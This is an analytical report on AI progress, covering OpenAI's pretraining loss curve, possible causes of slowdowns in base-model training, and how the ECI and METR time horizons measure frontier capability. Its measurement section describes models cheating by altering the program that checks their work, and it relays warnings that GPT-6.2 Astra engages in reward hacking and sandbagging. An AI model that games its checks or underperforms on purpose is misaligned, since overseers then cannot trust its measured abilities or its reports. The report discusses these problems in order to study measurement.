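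No evidence has emerged that this happened. The best argument against it is the models' record on open mathematics problems, which were not part of the test. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models such problems for more than a year, and that "groundbreaking results" began only when it upgraded to a model at about 0.76. Memorising the company's code would not have helped with those problems. Better post-training might have, so the results don't prove that the whole fall in loss was genuine, but they make it very unlikely that a leak explains all of it.

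#### The unknown floor

No model can reach a loss of zero, because nobody could predict every choice a programmer makes. The lowest achievable loss is the entropy of the code, and OpenAI doesn't know what that is.

The significance of the recent fall depends on where the floor is. If the floor is 0.6, GPT-4 was 0.31 above it and the model at 0.76 is 0.16 above it, so OpenAI has removed nearly half of GPT-4's avoidable loss. If the floor is 0.3, it has removed about a quarter. Pachocki expects the curve to flatten as models approach the floor, and expects each small gain to bring a larger jump in intelligence. A second flat stretch in the curve could therefore mean something different from the first.

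The floor can't explain the first lull, because OpenAI's later models scored far below 0.9 on the same test. There was still plenty left to learn from 2023 to 2025, so people who thought pretraining had hit a fundamental limit at GPT-4's level were wrong, at least for code.

Together, these problems do not change the broad shape. The flat stretch may hide a modest improvement around GPT-4o, and the figure of seven is uncertain, but no single known problem could easily produce a fall of 0.15.

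### Why the loss fell in 2026

OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and "only in a smaller part to automation". It adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. This is OpenAI's account of its own work, given in a footnote without figures. But Pachocki's essay warns that AI may soon transform pretraining research, which gave him a reason to play up automation. The statement is more believable because he played it down instead.

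gw's explanation, two years of failed scaling and then a repair, also gives research and compute the main role. While the large runs were failing, OpenAI's researchers went on finding improvements, and in early 2026 the company applied them all at once. It also had far more computing power than its last successful run had needed, so it could scale up several times in quick succession.

Two pieces of public information support this. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. That date is very close to the break in METR's fit. gw also guesses that the model behind the mathematics results was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining, which would put it five or six months after Spud. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so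 OpenAI would have had time for another run.

The timing shows that gw's account is possible. Its weakest part is the claim that training runs failed for two years. gw calls this common knowledge but links to SemiAnalysis for it, so gw's account doesn't independently confirm SemiAnalysis's claim. Epoch AI's explanation, that OpenAI chose to focus on post-training a smaller model, would produce the same flat line. A chart of finished models omits failed runs, so it can't show which explanation is right.

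Cotra and Denain offer hypotheses about the break and discuss what further data would help interpret it. gw objects that they left out the ordinary explanation of repaired pretraining and stored-up progress, and calls their main chart clickbait because many people will look at it and read no further. The complaint about the omission is fair if the aim is to explain the break, since Brockman's remark was already public. It doesn't affect the fit, which describes how fast the loss fell, whatever the cause.

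The best evidence on how much automation could have contributed comes from another company. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* relays a METR investigation which found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of that acceleration. If automation had doubled the rate at which OpenAI's loss was falling, it would have risen from 0.022 a year to 0.044. The observed rate was 0.156, so more than two-thirds of it would still need another explanation. The comparison is rough, because capability and loss don't necessarily improve at the same rate, but it agrees with OpenAI's ranking of the causes.

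Even the estimate for Anthropic is in dispute. nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's ECI scores sped up only in late 2025, not in 2024 like OpenAI's. OpenAI's acceleration came from reasoning training, when coding agents were still too weak to have caused it. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration should not have the same cause, about a year later. If it does, automation contributed less to Anthropic's progress than METR thinks, and probably less to OpenAI's too.

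The explanations matter mainly for forecasting. If OpenAI was catching up after a long delay, the rate of 0.156 a year since February 2026 should not last, and the average over the whole period is a better guide. By gw's dating, log-perplexity fell from 0.91 to 0.76 in about three and a half years, or 0.043 a year. At that rate, OpenAI would take about 17 months to get from 0.76 to 0.70. At 0.156 a year, it would take less than five months. A lasting contribution from automation, or a steady supply of new compute, would make the shorter estimate more likely.

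Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date, which would make it much easier to tell why the newer models improved. If they had a lower loss than older models for the same compute, much of the improvement would be due to better research, but if they were just further along the older models' trend line, it would be due to larger runs.

### Anthropic's curve

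On 4 December 2026, Kaplan responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's pretraining loss curve. Loss fell over time at both companies. Anthropic could still have had a flat stretch, because OpenAI's loss also fell overall despite hardly moving for almost three years.

Comparing the two companies' scores directly would be a mistake because the companies use different test data and train on different mixtures of text. A lower score at one company wouldn't show that it had the better base model. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief made the same objection about developers' scores in general. The useful comparisons are between models from the same company, and between the dates when each company's curve bends.

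Those dates could help settle the dispute about Anthropic's acceleration. Reasoning training leaves pretraining loss unchanged, so if Anthropic's loss kept falling at its old rate through late 2025 while its ECI scores began rising faster, nostalgebraist's explanation would become more likely. If the loss also began falling faster at about the same time, better pretraining was probably part of the cause, though the curve wouldn't show whether people or AI systems had improved it.

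## Why base-model training slows, and how to tell the causes apart

OpenAI's loss figures show that its base models barely improved for almost three years, but they don't show why. The reason matters for predicting what comes next. A developer that has run out of returns from pretraining will probably disappoint again with its next base model, while one that was waiting for chips may make a big jump once it has them.

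Most explanations involve one or more of five causes: diminishing returns, better returns from reinforcement learning, a wait for hardware, failed runs and deliberate pauses. Several can operate at once, and probably did at OpenAI.

### Diminishing returns

Scaling laws are equations that predict a model's pretraining loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. The best known comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and fitted this equation to the results:

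L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss no model could avoid. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. Those two terms together are the reducible loss.

The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the second term is 0.084 and the third is 0.163. Its predicted loss is therefore 1.94, of which 0.247 is reducible.

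Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with ten times the compute can afford about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the text. The two terms then fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the reducible loss drops by 29 percent. A developer who splits the compute in the best possible way does slightly better. In that case the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), where C is compute. The exponent is −0.154, and 10^(−0.154) is 0.70, so **ten times the compute removes about 30 percent of the reducible loss.**

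Each further tenfold increase in compute removes 30 percent of the remaining reducible loss. Returns diminish because each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and lowers the loss by less, but in the equation more compute always lowers the loss further. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed DeepMind's data from the paper's charts and found that the published equation fitted it badly. With their own exponents, about 0.35 and 0.37, ten times the compute removes 34 percent of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 50 times the compute instead of 90. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) relaxed the assumption that all the text has to be new, and found that a model learns almost as much from up to four passes over the same text as from the same total amount of new text.

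#### The case that pretraining is exhausted

People who think pretraining no longer yields worthwhile gains usually start with GPT-4.5. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts its pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's. OpenAI's launch video showed only small improvements over GPT-4o and worse performance than o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost a fiftieth as much. About six weeks later, OpenAI announced it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* adds that xAI's Grok 3 reportedly used about ten times more compute and also disappointed. Two companies are less likely than one to have botched a large training run, so Grok 3 makes a general cause more plausible.

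A shortage of text could limit the gains from training larger models. If the developer in the Chinchilla example could find no more text, the third term would stay at 0.163, and even an infinitely large model would only lower the loss from 1.94 to 1.85. A developer with ten times the compute and enough new text would lower it to 1.86. Text written by AI models might make up for the shortage, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that synthetic data is still not replacing real data in pretraining. It also reports that published parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years.

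A panel of 12 experts chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge supported this argument in the five-yearly report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published on 10 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, writes that the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but thinks scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

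This is a serious case because a tenfold increase in compute produced a model few customers wanted, and another company had a similar experience. The next increase also needs text that may not exist, and a panel of independent experts expects the industry to take a different approach.

#### The replies

GPT-4.5's disappointing reception is weak evidence about returns to pretraining, because people compared GPT-4.5 with the wrong model. By February 2025, OpenAI had spent two years improving GPT-4 through post-training and had also released reasoning models, so hardly anyone compared GPT-4.5 with the original GPT-4.

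*Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* tries to isolate the effect of pretraining by using Meta's Llama 3 family. Meta released eight text-only versions within eight months of 2024, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so training methods changed little between them. A line fitted to their benchmark scores and compute predicts a score for a model with GPT-4.5's compute, and GPT-4.5 matches or beats it. But the test is biased in GPT-4.5's favor because Meta trained its smallest Llamas partly on the outputs of larger ones. This makes the small models unusually good for their compute, which flattens the line and lowers the score it predicts for GPT-4.5.

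A commenter on *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* argues that the increase was also smaller than it sounds. Some of the models that people compared with GPT-4.5 had probably used about four times GPT-4's compute, so GPT-4.5's compute advantage over them was around threefold. By the Chinchilla exponents, a threefold increase removes only 16 percent of the reducible loss. The commenter expects compute to grow by a factor of 1,700 to 3,500 between GPT-4 and the training systems of 2028 to 2030, so one threefold step is a poor guide to the effect of that growth.

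The flat parameter counts are weak evidence too. Stanford HAI notes that frontier developers no longer report how many parameters their models have, while training compute, which outsiders can estimate, has kept rising.

The most damaging reply to the AI100 report came 12 days later, when OpenAI's figures showed its pretraining loss falling steeply in 2026. But OpenAI measured its loss on code, so a shortage of good prose could still be holding back other abilities, and the panel's complaint about cost stands. The panel also didn't forecast a plateau in capability. According to Smith's summary in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, it expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues.

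Training larger base models brings diminishing returns, but it did not hit a wall at GPT-4's level. If there were a wall, rivals' largest models should also disappoint, and each developer's new base models should have a higher loss than the trend from its older ones predicts for the same compute. With ordinary diminishing returns, the new models would stay on that trend. Outsiders can't check this for OpenAI until it publishes a chart of its loss against training compute, which Raschka has asked for.

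### Better returns from reinforcement learning

A developer can also choose not to scale up pretraining because extra compute would improve the model more elsewhere. Epoch AI explains GPT-5's small training run this way. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly a hundred times more compute to pretrain a model than to post-train it. Then reasoning techniques made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

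Epoch AI illustrates the difference with round numbers. Suppose OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. Tripling the pretraining budget would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training budget would cost another $4 million. Epoch AI also estimates that reasoning techniques give the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. OpenAI could therefore have matched GPT-4.5 with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, for a total of $22 million instead of $202 million.

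Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning needs tasks and data that take months to prepare, and it needs many experiments, each of which is slower and more expensive on a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since as early as November 2023. So OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released that.

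No OpenAI document confirms this account, and Epoch AI describes the tenfold saving as a rough estimate, based on limited data, that varies by benchmark. Developers can also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. If OpenAI used GPT-4.5 this way for GPT-5, it isn't obvious whether GPT-5's total should include GPT-4.5's compute, and including it would reverse the comparison.

Still, the account fits what outsiders could see. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. A company that spends more on research while its flagship's final training run shrinks has probably found a better use for its compute. Outsiders could also see uneven progress, with the biggest gains on tasks that a program can score. WeirdML V2, the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, may be an example.

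### How long RL can substitute for a better base

RL began as a tiny share of training compute, so its early growth added little to the total. In Epoch AI's example, post-training uses a tenth as much compute as pretraining the smaller model. Epoch AI cites one estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would equal pretraining compute after four months and be ten times as large after eight. In September 2025, Epoch AI judged that this growth could not last much more than a year.

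In October 2025, Toby Ord estimated how much capability improves with more RL compute. His main evidence was a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while multiplying RL compute by 100 raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore raised the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, or about as much as a roughly threefold (√10) increase.

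Ord found the same ratio in later models. o3 was trained with about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3. A similar gap separated o3 from GPT-5 on tests of software engineering and science, which would fit another tenfold increase in RL.

The benefit of each tenfold step stays the same in Ord's account, but its cost doesn't:

| RL compute, as a share of pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in total from the previous row |
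|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 times |

The first tenfold increases in RL compute added little to total training compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested that the company had reached that point in July 2025. Ord estimated that a gain as large as the one between two GPT generations would take about a million times more RL compute. He thought that RL might be scaled up tenfold once more after GPT-5 without adding much to the total, but that further increases would add a lot.

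Ord's estimate rests on thin data, since OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes of the o1 charts and most of the curves come from one kind of mathematics test. How he divides the credit between RL and inference is also debatable. By his own account, RL let models make productive use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. A model without that training couldn't improve as much by thinking longer, so some of the gain he attributes to inference is arguably a result of RL.

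Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes the related worry that recent gains depend on ever more expensive answers. One reader suggests checking this by comparing how fast the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles with how fast the time horizon doubles. If the horizon doubles faster, higher spending per answer can't be the whole explanation.

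RL may also improve a model more when the base is better. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* cites open-source experiments in which RL worked much better on models with more pretraining. This may be because RL needs some successful attempts to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries and the developer samples 100 attempts, the chance of seeing even one success is about 1 percent. If a better base raises the success rate to one in 100, that chance rises to 63 percent, and the model is much more likely to learn from the problem. Training an old base on easier problems first can provide some of the same benefit, which is one reason nobody can say exactly how far RL can improve that base.

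Customers' costs and varied needs give developers more reasons to return to pretraining. As an invented example, suppose a small model costs $2 per million tokens and needs 30,000 reasoning tokens for a task, for a total of 6 cents. A larger model that costs $10 per million but needs only 5,000 tokens would do the task for 5 cents. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* predicts more generally that a bigger model will become the cheaper option once reasoning chains get long enough. It also points out that RL in one area can damage abilities in others, so a company whose customers want many different things would have to run RL across a very large set of tasks.

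OpenAI's return to better base models in early 2026 supports part of Ord's case, because a company would do this if it were running out of RL gains that take little compute. But Ord also thought that scaling up pretraining had stalled, and that developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. The 2026 loss figures count against that. OpenAI made the switch within months of GPT-5, so nobody learned how long RL alone could have kept its models improving.

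### Waiting for hardware

Memory limits can make a very large model too expensive to serve, even if the developer has enough chips to train it. The model's weights have to sit in the fast memory attached to the chips while it answers requests. At a common level of precision, each parameter takes one byte, so a model with 7 trillion parameters needs 7 terabytes, plus room for a working record of every conversation in progress. If the weights don't fit in one group of tightly linked chips, the chips have to exchange data over slower connections for every token. The delay is tolerable for a short answer but becomes a serious problem for a chain of reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

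The limit also applies to RL, because a model in training has to generate huge numbers of attempts. A developer can therefore have a large base model but lack the compute to teach it to reason.

The commenter on *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* works out what this might have meant for GPT-4.5. A three-month run on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 40 percent utilisation performs about 3 × 10^26 operations, or up to twice that at lower precision. Many large models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. The commenter assumes one in eight, for which the best ratio may be 120 training tokens per active parameter. A model with N active parameters then needs 6 × N × 120N, or 720N², operations to train. With 5 × 10^26 operations, N is about 830 billion, and the model has nearly 7 trillion parameters in total.

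Until 2025, the best widely available Nvidia server had 1.5 terabytes of memory, so a model of that size would have needed at least five of them. The commenter estimated that such servers made long reasoning practical only for models of 1 to 3 trillion parameters. Nvidia's next system, the GB200 NVL72, links 72 chips in a rack with 13.7 terabytes, so the model would fit in one rack and leave nearly half the memory free. Racks due in 2028 should have 147 terabytes.

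These are guesses, because OpenAI has never published the model's size, but they fit GPT-4.5's high price and short life in the API, and OpenAI's decision to build GPT-5 on a smaller model. If memory was the obstacle, larger reasoning models should have appeared soon after the new racks were in wide use, and OpenAI's better base models did arrive in early 2026. The commenter says the limit doesn't apply to Google's TPU chips, so Google should have been able to serve larger models earlier. If Google had the same lull at the same time, memory on Nvidia's chips would be a poor explanation.

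New training clusters also arrive in steps. By the same commenter's figures, the largest went from about 24,000 A100 chips in 2022 to 100,000 H100s in 2024 and 400,000 newer chips in 2026, with computing speed increasing about twelvefold every two years. A company that trains one very large model per cluster would go about two years between such models even if nothing went wrong.

### Failed runs

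Large training runs are fragile. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while pretraining its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, or nearly eight a day. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Engineers handle most interruptions by restarting from a saved copy. The more damaging failures are the ones they notice late, such as a software bug that slightly corrupts the learning, or a design that worked in small experiments but fails at full size.

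A run can also finish properly and still fail commercially. Epoch AI cites Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but did not clearly beat the best models from other companies. Other expensive runs fell short too. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, although compute for the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year. Epoch AI and Understanding AI both suspect that GPT-4.5 began as an attempt at GPT-5.

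Failed runs are hard to see from outside because companies rarely announce them. The likely signs are a long period of heavy spending with no new flagship, a model the company announces but never releases, and accounts from former staff. The clearest sign comes later, when the company puts its accumulated improvements into its next base model and that model is unusually good. gw thinks this happened at OpenAI in 2026.

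A repaired training process and new hardware would both produce a sudden jump, at about the same date. The break that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in February 2026 could therefore have either cause. A gradual shift of compute back from RL to pretraining should produce a smoother change, but the difference would be easy to miss with only a few models on each side of the break.

### Deliberate pauses

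OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, after containment failures. On 18 August it announced that it had paused RL training for two weeks on models meant for deployment, and it kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August. It paused again in late September. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October.

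The pauses also affected what OpenAI released. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Anyone watching only the release calendar would have seen a gap of more than two months after GPT-6 Astra, although the company already had a newer model.

The August pause covered only RL, which is separate from pretraining. The September pause covered training, evaluation and inference with tool use. Developers train agents with tool use, but they don't ordinarily pretrain base models that way. So neither pause is evidence that OpenAI stopped work on its next base model, and nothing in its published figures suggests that it did.

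If an RL pause has a visible effect, it should be in the skills that post-training teaches. *AI #197*, a newsletter issue from early December, judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent but less useful in many ways. One might expect this from a strong base model whose post-training was interrupted. But one reviewer's impression is weak evidence, and stricter safety training could have had the same effect.

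Anthropic's delay is the clearer case of a pretraining pause. In a statement quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei gives its length as "at least six weeks" and says that no safety or security incident caused it. A commenter in the same discussion objects that Anthropic might just have finished a round of pretraining and moved its compute to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replies that a false public claim would risk exposure by a whistleblower.

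Tech Trenches is sceptical of the announcement but supplies the best evidence that the delay happened. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Companies face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. Only an evaluator with access to the company's plans and computing records could check the dates.

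A six-week pause is also too short to detect from outside. The largest runs take three to four months, and the time between base models varies by more than that. If a pause explains a years-long lull, there should be a public commitment, a stated condition for ending it, and preferably an independent observer.

An industry-wide agreement could one day produce such a lull. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, by Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), examines a rule against training any model with a lower pretraining loss for at least the next few months. They think the rule would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down, partly because developers could game the measure. OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2025 points to another weakness, since its models improved a great deal while their pretraining loss hardly changed. OpenAI also proposes limits based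 on other measurements.

### Telling the causes apart

The most useful comparison is with rival developers. If every developer's base models stop improving together, the cause is probably a shared shortage of data or chips, but if only one developer stalls, its own choices or mistakes are more likely. It also helps to check whether the developer finished a large run during the lull. OpenAI finished GPT-4.5 during its lull, so a complete inability to pretrain can't explain its record.

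The shift to RL is the best-supported explanation for OpenAI's slowdown in base-model training from 2023 to 2025. It fits the company's rising research spending and GPT-5's small training run, and McGrew, its former chief research officer, described it. Memory limits probably strengthened the incentive to shift by making a reasoning version of GPT-4.5 impractical. Failed runs may have contributed, but the evidence for them is mostly an unsourced claim by SemiAnalysis. The later fall in loss rules out exhaustion at GPT-4's level, and OpenAI announced no pause in those years.

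| Cause | Traces to look for | What it implies for the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Large models appear but cost far more for modest gains, at several companies; loss stays on the old line against compute, or rises above it if data has run out | A modest improvement at a much higher training cost |
| Better returns from RL | Research spending rises while final training runs shrink; gains are largest on tasks a program can score | More gains on the old base for a while, then a larger base once RL costs as much as pretraining |
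| Waiting for hardware | Large models are expensive, short-lived or lack a reasoning version; companies with other chips are less affected | A large jump within months of the new chips arriving |
| Failed runs | Heavy spending without a new flagship; announced models that never appear; accounts from former staff | Uncertain timing, then an unusually large jump if the company fixes the problem |
| Deliberate pause | A public commitment with dates and conditions, ideally one that outsiders can check | A later model of similar or better quality; after an RL pause, the base may be unaffected |

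## Measuring whether frontier capability has slowed

The best available capability may or may not slow during one developer's lull, whatever the cause, and finding out takes repeated measurement of the frontier. METR published its newest measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research, and its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The main finding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), was that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

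METR saw no plateau on the tasks that are easiest to score. How much we can conclude from this depends on how the two main measures, the ECI and METR's time horizon, work and where they stop working.

### How the ECI puts many benchmarks on one scale

A score of 60 percent on an easy test can mean less than 20 percent on a hard one, and few models have taken every test. Epoch AI handles both problems with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

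score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI fits all these values together to match the known scores as closely as possible. It can then compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks through other models that were tested on both benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

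Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a is 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 would score 50 percent, one at 150 would score 73, one at 170 would score 95 and one at 180 would score 98. Going from 140 to 150 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 170 to 180 adds only three. A few faulty questions could hide that three-point gain. Because of this effect, called saturation, the index stays informative only if harder benchmarks continue to be added and enough models are tested on them.

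Scores for the top models are already becoming less certain. In Epoch AI's table of 2 September 2026, from just before GPT-6 Astra came out, Claude Fable 5 led with a score of 162.5 and a 90 percent interval of 159.3 to 165.8. That interval is nearly twice as wide as the one for GPT-5.2, which scored nine points lower.

New results also change old scores, because Epoch AI re-estimates all the scores together. In its earlier table, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 152.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, scored 154.0. A reader would have concluded that OpenAI's model had failed to catch its older rival, and might have called that a sign of slowing. In the later table, each score moved by only about a point, to 153.3 and 153.1, which put GPT-5.2 slightly ahead.

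A less visible problem is that a steady rise in the index might partly result from how people make benchmarks. dprkay (2026), a critic of METR's recent work, suggests in *dprkay's Shortform* that ECI scores may tend to form straight lines because benchmark makers react to new models and developers react to new benchmarks. If so, the index would be slow to show a real slowdown or speedup.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

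METR measures difficulty in human working time. For the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on two existing sets of software and research tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench, and on 66 new shorter tasks. They then had models attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

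P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and b measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The 80 percent horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/b). For example, if b is 0.6, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours has an 80 percent horizon of about two and a half hours.

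The estimate is reliable only if there are enough tasks near the model's horizon. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original figures mostly took people eight hours or less. If a model solves nearly all of them, it is hard to tell from the data whether its horizon is 15 hours or 60.

By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. Newsroom America reports that the horizon doubled every four months in METR's original plot. At that pace, the interval covers more than 14 months of progress. Cotra adds that human completion times for long tasks are more often guessed than measured.

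Adding long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars. METR's November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. But many of those lengths are probably estimates, so the longer tasks may extend the scale without making its upper end precise.

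When METR changes its tasks, it can't always re-test older models. For its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, which is reassuring about the trend up to then.

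Cheating makes long horizons even harder to measure. A model cheats if it gets a passing score without doing the task, such as by changing the program that checks its work. Suppose METR had 20 tasks of 16 hours each, and a model solved eight honestly and passed four more by cheating. Its success rate would be 40 percent if METR counted the cheating as failure and 60 percent if METR counted it as success, so its horizon could be below or above 16 hours. Four doubtful runs would barely change the success rate on thousands of short tasks.

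This problem may be getting worse. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz warns users of GPT-6.2 Astra about reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the scorer intended) and sandbagging (performing below its ability). Reward hacking raises a model's measured horizon, while sandbagging lowers it.

### The latest readings

These are the most useful recent figures. The last row comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026. OpenAI's ECI trend uses the company's own version of the index, as reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The 80 percent horizon comes from Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*.

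| Measure | Reading |
|---|---|
| Highest ECI score, 2 September 2026 | 162.5 (90% interval 159.3–165.8) |
| Frontier ECI trend since September 2024 | 14 points a year |
| OpenAI's own ECI trend since August 2025 | 16.4 points a year |
| METR 50% horizon, Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (95% interval 5.3–66) |
| METR 80% horizon, Claude Mythos Preview | 4 hours |
| OpenAI agents' success on research tasks of 2–4 hours, October 2026 | 46% |

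Naam also describes a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which puts the strongest available models at 30 to 40 hours. Todd converted scores on Anthropic's internal capability index into task lengths, so this range is an extrapolation and shouldn't be treated as another measured value.

Epoch AI's table is enough to test the claim that a plateau began with GPT-5 in August 2025. Under the definition proposed at the start, a plateau means that the best public score rises over 18 months at less than half its rate over the previous two years. In the two years before GPT-5's release, the best score rose from GPT-4's 126.2 to GPT-5's 150, or 11.9 points a year. Half that rate would add 8.9 points in 18 months, so any score above 158.9 within those 18 months refutes the claim. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026, less than nine months after GPT-5. GPT-4's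 score is uncertain, but using the bottom of its interval would raise the threshold only to about 161.

### How long a slowdown takes to detect

A claim that progress slowed last month is much harder to test. Suppose the ECI frontier normally rises 15 points a year and the rate suddenly halves:

| Time since the slowdown | Expected gain at the old rate | Gain at half the rate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
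| 3 months | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 12 months | 15.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 18 months | 22.5 | 11.3 | 11.3 |

After three months the shortfall is about two points. Re-estimation alone can move a score by one point, and the 90 percent interval for a leading model extends about three points either way, so a shortfall that small is not evidence of a slowdown.

That interval implies a standard error of about two points. To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, an observer should wait for a measured shortfall of about 3.3 points (1.645 × 2). If the rate of progress halves, the true shortfall reaches that size in a little over five months, but the observer then has only a 50 percent chance of detecting it, because measurement error is as likely to hide the shortfall as to exaggerate it. An 80 percent chance requires a true shortfall of about five points, which takes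 eight months if progress slows by half and 16 months if it slows by a quarter.

These times could be too long, since neighbouring models share many of the same tests and some of the same errors. But the calculation also assumes that the observer knows the old trend exactly and always has a new frontier model to score, which could make the times too short. Between releases the best public score doesn't change, so an observer can't tell a slowdown from an ordinary wait for the next model.

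Checking often also raises the risk of a false alarm. Someone who checks every three months for two years, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm each time, would have a 34 percent chance of at least one if the checks were independent. Successive checks use much of the same data, so the true risk is lower, but it is still well above 5 percent. With many newsletters and analysts checking, at least one will nearly always have a chart that seems to show a slowdown.

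Time horizons currently take even longer to show a slowdown. If the doubling time went from four months to eight, a year would bring 1.5 doublings instead of three, and the old trend would predict a horizon about 2.8 times as long as the new model's. But the upper end of Opus 4.6's confidence interval was 5.5 times its central estimate. With similar tasks and intervals, METR could still be unable to rule out the old trend after a full year of half-speed progress. METR may also take some time to test a new release, or skip it altogether, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

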